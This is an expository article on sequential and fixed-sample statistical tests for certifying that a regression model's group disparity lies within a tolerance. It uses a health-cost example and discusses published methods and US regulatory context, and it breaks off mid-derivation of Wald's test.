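# Sequential tests for certifying that a regression model's group disparity is within a tolerance

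## What a sequential fairness test decides about a regression model

A regression model learns from past examples to predict a number from information about a person or a case, such as next year's medical costs, a first-year grade average, or an insurance premium. Its predictions or errors may tend to be higher for one group of people than for another. A sequential fairness test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether such a difference is small enough to accept. An auditor collects predictions from both groups a few at a time, updates a measure of the evidence after each step, and stops once the evidence is strong enough to decide. In an ordinary test, the auditor would fix the sample size first and look at the result once.

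Wald, Robbins and other statisticians developed sequential analysis from the 1940s on, but its use for checking the fairness of algorithms is recent. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, give two practical reasons to use a sequential test, which lets the auditor stop as early as the evidence allows. An unfair model goes on harming people while the auditor gathers data, and the data may be expensive to collect or label.

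### Four measures of group difference

Let $X$ stand for a person's features, $A$ for the person's group (0 or 1), $Y$ for the true outcome and $f(X)$ for the model's prediction, with outcomes and predictions rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The simplest disparity is the gap in mean prediction:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A=0].$$

*Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2025) lists the requirement $\Delta=0$ as "equal mean" among its fairness criteria for regression. Measuring $\Delta$ takes only predictions and group labels, so an auditor can start on the day the model goes into use. Chugg and colleagues use a slightly more general definition, which allows conditions other than group membership alone, so an auditor can, for example, compare only people of the same age.

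The gap in mean error compares how wrong the model is about each group:

$$\Delta_e = \mathbb{E}[e(Y,f(X))\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[e(Y,f(X))\mid A=0].$$

Here the auditor also needs true outcomes, which for a yearly cost arrive a year late. The choice of the error function $e$ matters too, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) discuss several options in *Error Parity Fairness*. The signed difference $f(X)-Y$ shows whether the model predicted too much or too little. The absolute difference loses this information, and they expect it to be the right choice only rarely, because the two kinds of error usually have different consequences. Squaring the difference gives extra weight to large errors. Percentage errors suit outcomes of very different sizes, but they become very large when the true value is close to zero and are undefined at zero, which is a problem for medical costs because some people have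 none.

With the signed difference, the two gaps obey a simple identity:

$$\Delta_e = \Delta - \big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=0]\big).$$

Suppose the true costs of group 1 are 0.04 higher on average than those of the other group. A model that is right on average in both groups then has $\Delta=0.04$ and $\Delta_e=0$, and no model can bring both to zero. Someone has to decide, on non-statistical grounds, which of the two the audit will test.

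Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, define a criterion of another kind, bounded group loss. It sets a ceiling $\zeta$ on the average loss (a measure of prediction error, such as half the squared difference) in every group:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,f(X))\mid A=a]\le \zeta \quad\text{for each group } a.$$

This compares each group's average loss with the ceiling rather than with the other group's loss, so strictly speaking it is not a disparity. Under a ceiling of 0.10, average losses of 0.02 and 0.09 pass despite the 0.07 gap, while losses of 0.12 and 0.12 fail. Agarwal and colleagues consider this an advantage, because requiring equal losses can force a designer to make predictions worse for everyone else until they match those for the group that is hardest to predict.

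Averages can also hide a lot. If the model predicts 0.5 for everyone in group 0, and predicts 0 for half of group 1 and 1 for the other half, the mean gap is zero although the model treats the groups very differently. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compare whole distributions of predictions. For each group they take the largest gap, over all thresholds $z$, between $G_a(z)$, the share of group $a$ with a prediction of at least $z$, and $G(z)$, the same share in the whole population, and they allow it some slack $\varepsilon_a$:

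$$\sup_{z\in[0,1]}\big|\,G_a(z)-G(z)\,\big|\le\varepsilon_a .$$

The left-hand side is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A limit on this distance implies a limit on the mean gap. Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so a group's mean prediction equals the area under its curve $G_a(z)$. Therefore, if the two groups' curves stay within $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ of the overall curve, then $|\Delta|\le\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1$. A limit on the mean gap doesn't imply a limit on the distance, as the example with 0.5 showed.

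The two gaps and bounded group loss are all built from averages, so a sequential test for the mean of a stream of bounded numbers applies to each of them, with predictions, errors or losses as the input. Such a test does not cover the distributional gap, which is a maximum over infinitely many thresholds. It can cover one threshold chosen beforehand, because the share of people above that threshold is an average of yes-or-no values.

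### Where the tolerance comes from

Hardly any real model has a disparity of exactly zero, so with enough data a test of exact equality will flag nearly every model. The test therefore needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest disparity that counts as acceptable. The technical literature mostly leaves its value to the user. Agarwal and colleagues treat their slack as a setting the designer adjusts to trade fairness against accuracy, and Li and colleagues call their tolerance "user-specified". Specific values have to come from law and regulation, which contain few of them.

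The best-known figure is the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule limits a ratio, so no single value of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to it. Selection rates of 50% and 40% sit exactly on the limit, and so do rates of 5% and 4%, although the first pair differs by ten percentage points and the second by one. Because the rule covers yes-or-no decisions, it applies to a regression model only where somebody turns the predictions into selections, for instance by admitting everyone above a cut-off.

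The rule's official standing is also in doubt. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations after the Justice Department called them unlawful in an opinion dated June 9, 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind much of the text. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

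Colorado has come closer to limiting a numerical outcome. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* concerns life insurers that use outside consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, directly or through an algorithm. An insurer would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from name and location. It would then fit a linear regression of the premium rate per $1,000 of cover on that estimate, and could control for policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use. If the difference between a group and White policyholders is statistically significant (p < .05) and the premium rate is at least 5% above the average for all policies, the insurer would have to search for the variables responsible. The draft sets a similar limit of five percentage points for approval decisions.

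The 5% tolerance is relative to the average premium, so if the average is $2 per $1,000 of cover, the tolerance is ten cents per $1,000. The average comes from the same policies as the difference, so the tolerance shifts as data come in. An auditor who needs a fixed $\varepsilon$ would have to take the average from an earlier period.

The draft, including its 5% limit on premiums, is still only a proposal. According to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025), the regulator released it for informal comment on September 28, 2023, and the life insurers' trade association responded with its own version in June 2024. Colorado has adopted a rule on governance and risk management, which was extended to health and auto insurers from October 15, 2025, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers*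 (2025). That rule requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing in annual reports, but there are no standards for the testing yet, so the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) waived the description for life insurers' 2024 and 2025 reports. The regulator reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026, and according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* the waiver now covers life, auto and health insurers until Colorado adopts testing rules.

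### A health-cost model with a tolerance of 0.05

The procedures for testing a gap are easier to compare on a single example, such as a model that predicts a person's yearly health cost, scaled to $[0,1]$. If 1 stands for $50,000, a prediction of 0.2 means $10,000. Gursoy and Kakadiaris cite care-management programmes that chose patients by predicted cost and, as a result, treated racial groups differently.

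At each step $t$ the auditor draws one person at random from each group and records the difference between the two predictions:

$$D_t = f(X_t^{1})-f(X_t^{0}).$$

The differences lie between $-1$ and $1$, are independent, and have standard deviation 0.3. Their mean is the signed gap $\Delta$. If a programme admits the people with the highest predicted costs, a positive gap puts group 0 at a disadvantage. The tolerance is $\varepsilon=0.05$, or $2,500 a year on the scale above, and the permitted error probability is $\alpha=5\%$.

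An auditor examines two models. The compliant model has a true gap of 0.02 and the violating model has a true gap of 0.10, but the auditor does not know either figure.

The compliant model is harder to decide because its gap is only 0.03 from the tolerance, compared with 0.05 for the violating model. After $n$ pairs, the average difference has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to 0.05 after 36 pairs and to 0.03 after 100. All else being equal, the test therefore takes nearly three times as much data to decide on the compliant model.

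### Two null hypotheses and two errors

A statistical test looks for evidence against a null hypothesis, and it controls only the error of rejecting a null that is true. The auditor's choice of null therefore determines which wrong conclusion the test controls. For a tolerance, the null can be either that the disparity is within the tolerance or that it exceeds it.

| | Compliance null | Violation null |
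|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | $\Delta\le 0.05$ | $\Delta\ge 0.05$ |
| Rejecting it means | a violation has come to light | the model earns a certificate |
| Wrongly rejecting it is | a false alarm | a false certificate |
| Not rejecting it means | no violation found so far | no certificate so far |

Most published fairness tests use the compliance null or its stricter form, in which the gap is exactly zero. Chugg and colleagues start from equality of the group means and then extend their test to the null $|\Delta|\le\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues take "the regressor is fair" as their null and report that their test has higher specificity than permutation tests, which judge a gap by randomly reshuffling the group labels. Higher specificity means that the test flags fewer fair models, but it doesn't measure how many unfair models the test misses.

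A failure to reject does not show that a model complies, because a test with too little data often misses violations. Gursoy and Kakadiaris nevertheless conclude that a system is fair if an Anderson–Darling test comparing the groups' error distributions does not reject. In the health-cost example, suppose the auditor collects 20 pairs from the violating model and runs an ordinary one-sided 5% test of the compliance null. The standard error is 0.067, so the test rejects only if the average difference exceeds $0.05+1.645\times0.067\approx0.16$. With a true gap of 0.10, that happens about 18% of the time, and the other 82% of audits miss a gap twice the permitted size. With 100 pairs, the test still misses it about half the time. An auditor who collects next to no data will almost never find a violation, so if a failure to reject counted as a certificate, certificates would be easiest to get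 with very little testing.

A weakness of Colorado's draft is that it never tests whether the true premium difference is below the 5% limit. An insurer whose difference is not statistically significant need do no further testing, however large the estimate, and an insurer with few policies will seldom get a significant result. If the difference is significant, the insurer only compares the estimate with 5%.

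To certify a model, the auditor has to reject the violation null. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of compliance, so too little data leads to no certificate. If gaps in both directions matter, the violation null also includes $\Delta\le-0.05$, and the auditor has to rule out violations in both directions.

An auditor can test both nulls on the same data, and the result at any point is a certificate, a violation, or no verdict yet. A model whose gap is exactly 0.05 satisfies both nulls, so either verdict would be an error. A test that keeps both errors rare will usually keep sampling such a model indefinitely. Some procedures avoid this with an indifference zone, a band of disparities next to the tolerance for which they give no guarantee.

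### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

Even with the right null, testing repeatedly as data arrive can produce too many false rejections. A 5% test has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null if the auditor runs it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Rerunning it after every new batch and stopping at the first rejection raises that chance, because each run is another opportunity for a false rejection.

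Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 how much repeated looks at the data raise a test's error rate. With equally spaced looks, the error rate of a 5% test rises to 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000, as Lakens reports in *Sequential Analysis*. McPherson calculated in 1974 that it is nearly 20% after ten looks, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Five independent 5% tests would have a 22.6% chance of at least one false rejection ($1-0.95^5$), and ten would have a 40.1% chance. The actual figures are lower because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

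The usual test statistic will eventually cross any fixed threshold, even when the null hypothesis is exactly true. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running averages stray. An auditor who keeps testing as data arrive can therefore eventually reject any null hypothesis.

Colorado's draft would have the same problem. Insurers would repeat the significance test every year on all the data accumulated so far, using the same .05 threshold. If the yearly batches are about equal in size, an insurer whose premiums show no true difference for a given group has roughly a one in seven chance of a significant result for that group within five annual reports. The draft tests three groups, so the chance of at least one such result is higher. The separate 5% limit would excuse some of these insurers from further work, mainly those with enough policies for a precise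 estimate.

One remedy is to lower the threshold. McPherson found that in his ten-look scenario, a threshold of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall error at 5%. But the auditor must fix the number of looks in advance, and someone monitoring a deployed model may not know how many there will be. A guarantee is called *anytime-valid* if it holds at every sample size at once, however the auditor chooses when to stop. At any one sample size, an anytime-valid test needs stronger evidence to reject than an ordinary test would.

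### Stopping times, e-processes and Ville's inequality

The *stopping time* $\tau$ of a sequential test is the sample size at which the test ends. The auditor's decision to stop at step $t$ can depend only on the data seen by then. For example, the auditor can stop when the average difference first exceeds 0.12, but not just before the average starts to fall, because that would require knowing the next observation. If a test ends only when it rejects, with $\tau=\infty$ when it never does, then an anytime-valid error rate of $\alpha$ means that $\mathbb{P}(\tau<\infty)\le\alpha$ whenever the null is true.

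An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence with this property built in. It is a sequence of nonnegative numbers $E_1,E_2,\dots$, each computed from the data up to that step, such that

$$\mathbb{E}[E_\tau]\le 1\quad\text{for every stopping time }\tau,\text{ if the null is true.}$$

The test statistic is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null. If the null is true, the bets are fair or worse than fair, so no rule for when to stop can raise the expected wealth above 1. If the null is false, good bets make the wealth grow. The betting test of Chugg and colleagues applies this construction to prediction gaps.

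Take the null that a coin is fair, and a gambler who stakes everything on heads at every toss. After $t$ heads in a row the wealth is $2^t$, and the first tail ends the game at zero. To reach 20 the gambler needs five heads in a row, which takes the wealth to 32 and has probability $1/32$, or about 3%. *Ville's inequality* gives a limit of this sort for every e-process: if the null is true,

$$\mathbb{P}(E_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t\ge 1)\le\alpha .$$

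The proof is short. Let $\tau$ be the first step at which $E_t\ge1/\alpha$, with $\tau=\infty$ if there is none. For any fixed $n$, "stop at $\tau$ or at $n$, whichever comes first" is also a stopping time, so the expected value there is at most 1. Since the process is never negative, dropping the cases in which it has not crossed by step $n$ cannot increase the expectation, and in the remaining cases its value is at least $1/\alpha$:

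$$1\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[E_{\min(\tau,n)}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[E_\tau\,\mathbf 1\{\tau\le n\}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{P}(\tau\le n).$$

Hence $\mathbb{P}(\tau\le n)\le\alpha$ for every $n$, and letting $n$ grow without limit gives $\mathbb{P}(\tau<\infty)\le\alpha$.

For $\alpha=5\%$ the threshold is 20. An auditor may compute the e-process after every pair of predictions, for as long as the budget lasts, and reject the null the first time it reaches 20. If the null is true, the probability of ever rejecting it is at most 5%. To test for a violation, the auditor uses an e-process against the null that the model complies, and to certify compliance, one against the null that it violates the tolerance.

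The same device yields intervals. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$, one per sample size, that satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(\Delta\in C_t\ \text{for all } t\ge1)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with probability 95% at a fixed sample size, but if the auditor keeps recomputing it as data arrive, some interval will almost surely miss the true value. To build a confidence sequence, the auditor can run a separate e-process against each candidate value $m$ of the gap and let $C_t$ be the set of values whose e-process is still below $1/\alpha$ at step $t$. $C_t$ excludes the true gap only if that gap's e-process reaches $1/\alpha$, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most $\alpha$.

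In the health-cost example, the auditor would certify the model as soon as the whole interval lies below 0.05, declare a violation as soon as it lies above 0.05, and keep sampling while it contains 0.05. If every interval contains the true gap, neither verdict can be wrong, so a single 95% confidence sequence limits the probability of a false alarm and the probability of a false certificate to at most 5% each.

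## A fixed-sample certificate: the safety test in non-discriminatory linear regression

An auditor who fixes the sample size in advance needs only a single upper bound on the disparity, not a confidence sequence, and certifies the model if that bound is below the tolerance. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) builds a test of this kind into non-discriminatory linear regression (NDLR), a method for training regression models. The algorithm trains a linear model and returns it only if it passes the test, which means rejecting the violation null. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

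### The split, the candidate and the safety test

The user gives NDLR a data set, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$, which plays the role of $\alpha$. Each record holds a person's features $X$, true outcome $Y$ and group $T$. For a model with weights $\theta$ and predictions $\hat y(X,\theta)$, the *discriminatory statistic* is

$$d(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[\hat y(X,\theta)-Y\mid T=0]-\mathbb{E}[\hat y(X,\theta)-Y\mid T=1].$$

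This is the gap in mean signed error, with the groups in the opposite order from $\Delta_e$ above. Gaps in both directions count, so a model complies if $|d(\theta)|\le\varepsilon$.

The algorithm sets aside 80% of the records for the safety test. It uses the other 20% to look for a candidate, the linear model with the smallest mean squared error among those predicted to pass. To predict whether a model will pass, it adds the predicted margin of the safety test to the model's gap on the 20%. A bad prediction can leave the user without a certificate, but it cannot produce a false one.

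The safety test uses only the 80%. It pairs people from the two groups and records the difference between their errors, $Z_i$, for each pair. People left over in the larger group go unused, so the number of pairs $m$ is the size of the smaller group. The test then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its true mean. If every $Z_i$ lies in an interval of length $b$, the true mean exceeds

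$$\bar Z+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at most $\delta/2$. The algorithm computes the same bound for $-Z_i$, which covers gaps in the other direction. The larger of the two bounds is $|\bar Z|$ plus the margin, and the candidate passes if this is at most $\varepsilon$.

The published pseudocode describes $b$ as the range of a single prediction error, but the difference between two errors has twice that range. An implementation that uses the smaller value gets a margin only half as wide as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

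Thomas and colleagues give each bound half of $\delta$ because they want both to hold at once, but a certificate does not require this. A model's gap cannot be both above $\varepsilon$ and below $-\varepsilon$, so for any violating model a false certificate requires one particular bound to fail. Each bound can therefore use the full $\delta$, which reduces the amount of data needed.

The guarantee holds however poor the candidate is. The 80% of the data used for the test played no part in choosing the candidate, so the test can treat it as a fixed model, and a candidate that violates the tolerance passes with probability at most $\delta$. Even with $\delta = 0.05$, more than 5% of the models NDLR returns can violate the tolerance. If every candidate violates it, up to 5% of them pass, and every model returned is a violator. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the algorithm is useful, since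 an algorithm that always answered "No Solution Found" would satisfy it. Thomas and colleagues recommend their approach mainly where the user can fall back on an existing way to make the decision.

### What Hoeffding's inequality costs

Thomas and colleagues first tried NDLR on simulated job applicants. The average aptitude is 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and a résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. Ordinary least squares pulls every prediction towards the overall mean of zero, so it underrates the stronger group by a third of a point and overrates the weaker group by the same amount, which creates a gap of 0.67. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, NDLR never returned a violating model in 2,000 trials at each sample size, but it needed around 500,000 records to return a model in more than half of the trials.

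A variant called QNDLR replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, which estimates the spread of the $Z_i$ from the data. It needed only about 1,500 records, and its error rate also stayed below 5%. Its guarantee is approximate because the t-test assumes the average of the $Z_i$ is normally distributed.

The experiment on real data used only the t-test version. The models used nine entrance-exam scores to predict 43,303 Brazilian students' grade-point averages over their first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were 0.05. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all overpredicted men's grades relative to women's, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28. QNDLR's gap was 0.03, but its squared error was slightly higher.

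A test based on Hoeffding's inequality could not have certified any model here. The safety set holds at most about 17,300 pairs, and if predictions stay between 0 and 4, the difference between two errors has a range of 16. The margin alone is then about 0.165, more than three times the tolerance.

QNDLR returned a model in all 43,303 runs, but this is weak evidence about its error rate. Each run left out a single student, so the runs used almost identical data. The simulation is better evidence because its data sets were independent.

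In the health-cost example the model already exists, so every pair can go to the safety test. Suppose the sample gap is exactly 0.02. The upper bound clears 0.05 once the margin has shrunk to 0.03. The differences $D_t$ lie between −1 and 1, so $b=2$, and Hoeffding's inequality requires

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}\le 0.03,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{4\ln 20}{2\times0.03^2}\approx 6{,}660 .$$

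The normal approximation uses the standard deviation of 0.3 instead:

$$1.645\times\frac{0.3}{\sqrt n}\le 0.03,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\left(\frac{1.645\times0.3}{0.03}\right)^2\approx 270 .$$

| Pairs needed at a sample gap of 0.02 | Full 5% for each bound | 2.5% for each bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 6,660 | 8,200 |
| Normal approximation | 270 | 385 |

Most of the difference comes from the standard deviation. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution between −1 and 1, including one with half its weight on each end, which has a standard deviation of 1. The actual standard deviation is 0.3, and the required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation, which accounts for a factor of 11. The remaining factor of 2.2 arises because Hoeffding's formula overstates the probability of large deviations even for a normal distribution with standard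 deviation 1.

These figures are also somewhat low for planning. If the true gap is 0.02, the sample gap exceeds 0.02 about half the time, so an auditor with 270 pairs has only an even chance of getting a certificate. For an 80% chance, the auditor needs about 620 pairs with the normal approximation or 8,100 with Hoeffding's inequality.

The t-test bound can fail badly when the gap comes from rare, large differences. Suppose the two predictions agree in 95% of pairs and differ by 1 in the other 5%, so that the true gap is 0.05. A sample of 30 pairs has a 21% chance of containing no differences. The sample gap and the estimated spread are then both zero, so the t-test certifies the model. Health cost data could behave this way, because a few people account for much of the spending.

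### Later tests of exact equality

The published experiments for two later tests of regression models use no tolerance. The error-parity test of Gursoy and Kakadiaris compares the groups' whole error distributions. If it rejects equality, a permutation test is used to test for differences in mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. They applied it to five models that forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US counties in 2021, with at least 44,000 forecasts per model. They split the counties by whether the non-Hispanic White share of the population was above the national figure.

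The test rejected equality for all five models at the 1% level. The combined forecast was 10% too low on average in the whiter counties and 6% too low in the others. For Facebook's model the figures were 30% and 16%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the combined forecast's estimated gap would be acceptable and Facebook's would not, but the test rejects equality for both. The test also treats successive weeks in one county as separate observations, which probably overstates the evidence.

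Gursoy and Kakadiaris add that the method works well with small samples, since ten observations are enough for significance at the 1% level. But with ten observations, the test reaches that level only if the groups hardly overlap, so nearly any model would pass as fair.

Li and colleagues ask how far one would have to move the data, without changing anyone's group, before the model became exactly fair. Their test statistic $\mathcal T$ is the square of the smallest such distance, which they measure with the Wasserstein metric, a measure of the cost of turning one distribution into another. For a linear model with coefficients $\rho$ and the equal-mean criterion, their formula simplifies to

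$$\mathcal T=\frac{\hat p_0\,\hat p_1\,\hat\Delta^2}{\lVert\rho\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the sample gap in mean prediction and $\hat p_0,\hat p_1$ are the groups' shares of the sample. In this case the test is an ordinary test of the mean gap on a different scale. Under exact equality, $N\mathcal T$ approaches a multiple of a chi-square distribution as the sample size $N$ grows.

The simulations used 40 to 160 people and 100 repetitions per setting. With more than about 90 people, the test had more power than a permutation test. With 100 repetitions, however, an estimated 5% error rate is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. Li and colleagues then tested for a gap between girls and boys in six models that predicted Portuguese pupils' final grades on a scale from 0 to 20. One model of mathematics grades had a gap of 0.17 and counted as fair ($p=0.08$), while one model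 of Portuguese-language grades had a gap of 0.07 and counted as unfair ($p=0.01$). Judging the estimated gaps against a tolerance of 0.1 would reverse both results.

The theory does include a version with a tolerance, but its proof wrongly treats the distributions that are fair within a tolerance as a subset of the exactly fair ones. A tolerance admits more distributions, so the exactly fair ones are the subset.

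### Empirical likelihood and the edge of the tolerance

Two papers from 2026 use empirical likelihood, which needs no formula for the distribution of the data. To test a proposed value of the disparity, the method finds the most even weights on the observations for which the weighted disparity equals that value. The more uneven these weights must be, the stronger the evidence against the value. If $p_i$ are these weights for $n$ observations, the test statistic is $-2\sum_i\ln(np_i)$, which in large samples follows a chi-square distribution when the proposed value is true.

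*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines disparity as the difference between a group's mean and a reference value. The mean can be of any quantity, including a regression model's squared error. In simulations with squared error and 2,000 to 8,000 observations, the paper's nominal 95% confidence regions contained the true values in 93.65% to 95.45% of runs. Regions from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, contained them in 89.4% to 93.3%.

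What they call certification, however, tests the hypothesis that all disparities are exactly zero and issues a "certificate of fairness" if it fails to reject that hypothesis. It therefore does not control the rate of false certificates.

A separate part of the paper tests the null that the disparity is at most $\varepsilon$. This null covers many possible disparities but the test needs a single threshold, so Tang and colleagues set it for a disparity of exactly $\varepsilon$, where a false alarm is most likely. At that disparity, the estimate falls below $\varepsilon$ half the time, and the statistic is zero. The other half of the time, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is therefore the value that a chi-square variable exceeds 10% of the time, which is 2.71 rather than the usual 3.84. For any disparity below $\varepsilon$,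 the false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the sample grows.

The supplement gives the reverse test, which takes a violation as the null hypothesis. Tang and colleagues use it to flag groups with unusually low values, but an auditor could use it to certify a model. In the health-cost example, the test would need roughly the same 270 pairs as the normal approximation, because both use the observed spread.

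The January paper lets the auditor estimate the reference value from the same data without changing the thresholds, which can raise the error rate. If the auditor uses the other group's mean as the reference, estimated from equally many people with the same spread, but treats it as known, the standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$. A nominal 5% test then has an error rate of about 12%. Pairing avoids the problem because the auditor can test the mean of the differences $D_t$ directly against zero.

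In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (October 2026), Tang, Xie and Zhu require the error in an estimated reference to be negligible. Their constrained empirical likelihood test assumes that the auditor knows which direction of disparity would be harmful, and it uses the same threshold of 2.71. They call its purpose "violation certification", meaning that it certifies that a model breaks the tolerance, not that it complies. An auditor can add a correction for testing many groups at once.

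The paper also offers two more sensitive tests for early warnings, split empirical likelihood and an adjusted version. Both divide a group's data into halves and pair observations across them. The sums of the pairs depend on the disparity. The differences average zero whatever the disparity is, but they still enter the statistic and cause a false alarm 5% of the time, even for a group with no disparity. The false-alarm rates followed this pattern in simulations with a tolerance of 0.25, 2,000 runs per setting and samples of 30 to 1,000. For these settings, the theoretical rate when the disparity is exactly $\varepsilon$ is about 9% for the split test and 12.6% for the adjusted one.

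The adjusted test is an inefficient way to gain sensitivity. In large samples, it amounts to an ordinary one-sided test at the 8% level plus an independent 5% chance of an alarm from noise. An ordinary test at the 12.6% level has the same false-alarm rate at $\varepsilon$ and finds more violations. When the true disparity is two standard errors above the tolerance, the ordinary test detects the violation 80% of the time and the adjusted test 74%.

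### Testing again after a failure

All these tests assume they are run once, on a sample of fixed size, but a developer whose model fails will want to retrain it and try again. Thomas and colleagues keep the test data out of training because choosing a candidate with knowledge of those data can bias the result. A second attempt on the same data can break that separation. In the worst case, the developer adds the test records to the training data. A flexible model can then learn to give the two groups equal average predictions on those records, and so pass the test every time, while its gap for everyone else stays at 0.10.

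Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass even if the developer never sees the test data. Suppose a developer submits twenty models in turn, each with a true gap of exactly 0.05 and a 5% chance of passing. If the results are roughly independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. When the models are tested on the same data, similar ones tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this chance by an amount that is hard to know. Using a fresh sample for each attempt prevents overfitting to the test data, but the chance of a false pass still grows with each attempt.

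The developer can validly reuse the test data by agreeing beforehand to make at most $k$ attempts and learning only whether each one passed. After three failures, the developer knows only that three models failed, so the next model can't depend on anything else in the test data. The auditor can then test each model at level $\delta/k$, which keeps the total probability of a false certificate at or below $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues use the same correction in another algorithm, which chooses among a short list of medical treatment policies. With ten attempts and $\delta=5\%$, each test runs at 0.5%, and the health-cost model needs about 660 pairs instead of 270. This argument fails if the developer also learns the estimated gap after each failure.

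Adding data after a failure and testing again is a form of repeated looking, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the auditor tests 270 pairs, fails to certify, collects another 270 and runs the 5% test again on all 540. For a model with a gap of exactly 0.05, the probability of a false certificate rises from 5% to about 8%, and further rounds raise it more. Two planned tests at 2.5% each would keep the total within 5%, but the sample sizes needed depend on the gap, which the audit is meant to measure. Under the normal approximation, certifying with a single 5% test requires 270 pairs if the sample gap is 0.02, about 610 if it is 0.03, and more than 2,400 if it is 0.04.

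## Wald's sequential probability ratio test applied to a prediction gap

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) replaced the fixed sample size with two stopping boundaries. To use his sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the auditor chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$, a gap at which certifying the model would be an error, and a smaller gap $\eta$, at which the model should pass. After each pair of predictions, the test compares how likely the data so far are under each gap, and it stops when they are much more likely under one than the other.

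In the health-cost example, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\eta=0.02$. The auditor accepts a 5% chance ($\alpha$) that the test falsely certifies a model with a gap of 0.05, and a 20% chance ($\beta$) that it stops without certifying a model with a gap of 0.02.

### The running log-likelihood ratio

Assume for now that the differences $D_t$ are independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_m$ be the normal density with mean $m$. Each pair contributes the logarithm of a ratio of two densities:

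$$Z_t=\log\frac{p_\eta(D_t)}{p_\varepsilon(D_t)}=\frac{\varepsilon-\eta}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon+\eta}{2}-D_t\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.3$ this is $(0.035-D_t)/3$. A difference below the midpoint of 0.035 counts in favour of the smaller gap, and a difference above it counts in favour of the tolerance. Because the pairs are independent, their likelihoods multiply and the logarithms add up, so the evidence after $n$ pairs is $L_n=Z_1+\dots+Z_n$. The test then follows three rules:

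- Certify the model if $L_n\ge u$, where $u=\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=\log 16\approx 2.77$.
- Stop without a certificate if $L_n\le -v$, where $-v=\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\approx-1.56$.
- Otherwise, draw another pair.

An auditor can also apply the rules to the average difference. The test certifies when the average falls to $0.035-8.3/n$ and stops without certifying when it rises to $0.035+4.7/n$. After 100 pairs these limits are −0.048 and 0.082, so only an extreme average ends the audit. After 400 pairs they are 0.014 and 0.047.

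Reaching the lower boundary is weak evidence of a violation, because a model with a gap of 0.02 reaches it one time in five. An auditor who also wants to detect violations needs a second test whose null hypothesis is compliance, such as a test of a 0.05 gap against a 0.08 gap.

### Error bounds and overshoot

Let $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ be the error rates that the test really has. Any sequence of $n$ differences is $e^{L_n}$ times as likely under a gap of $\eta$ as under a gap of $\varepsilon$. For every sequence that ends in a certificate, this factor is at least $(1-\beta)/\alpha$. Adding up all such sequences gives

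$$1-\beta'=\mathbb P_\eta(\text{certificate})\;\ge\;\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\,\mathbb P_\varepsilon(\text{certificate})=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\,\alpha'.$$

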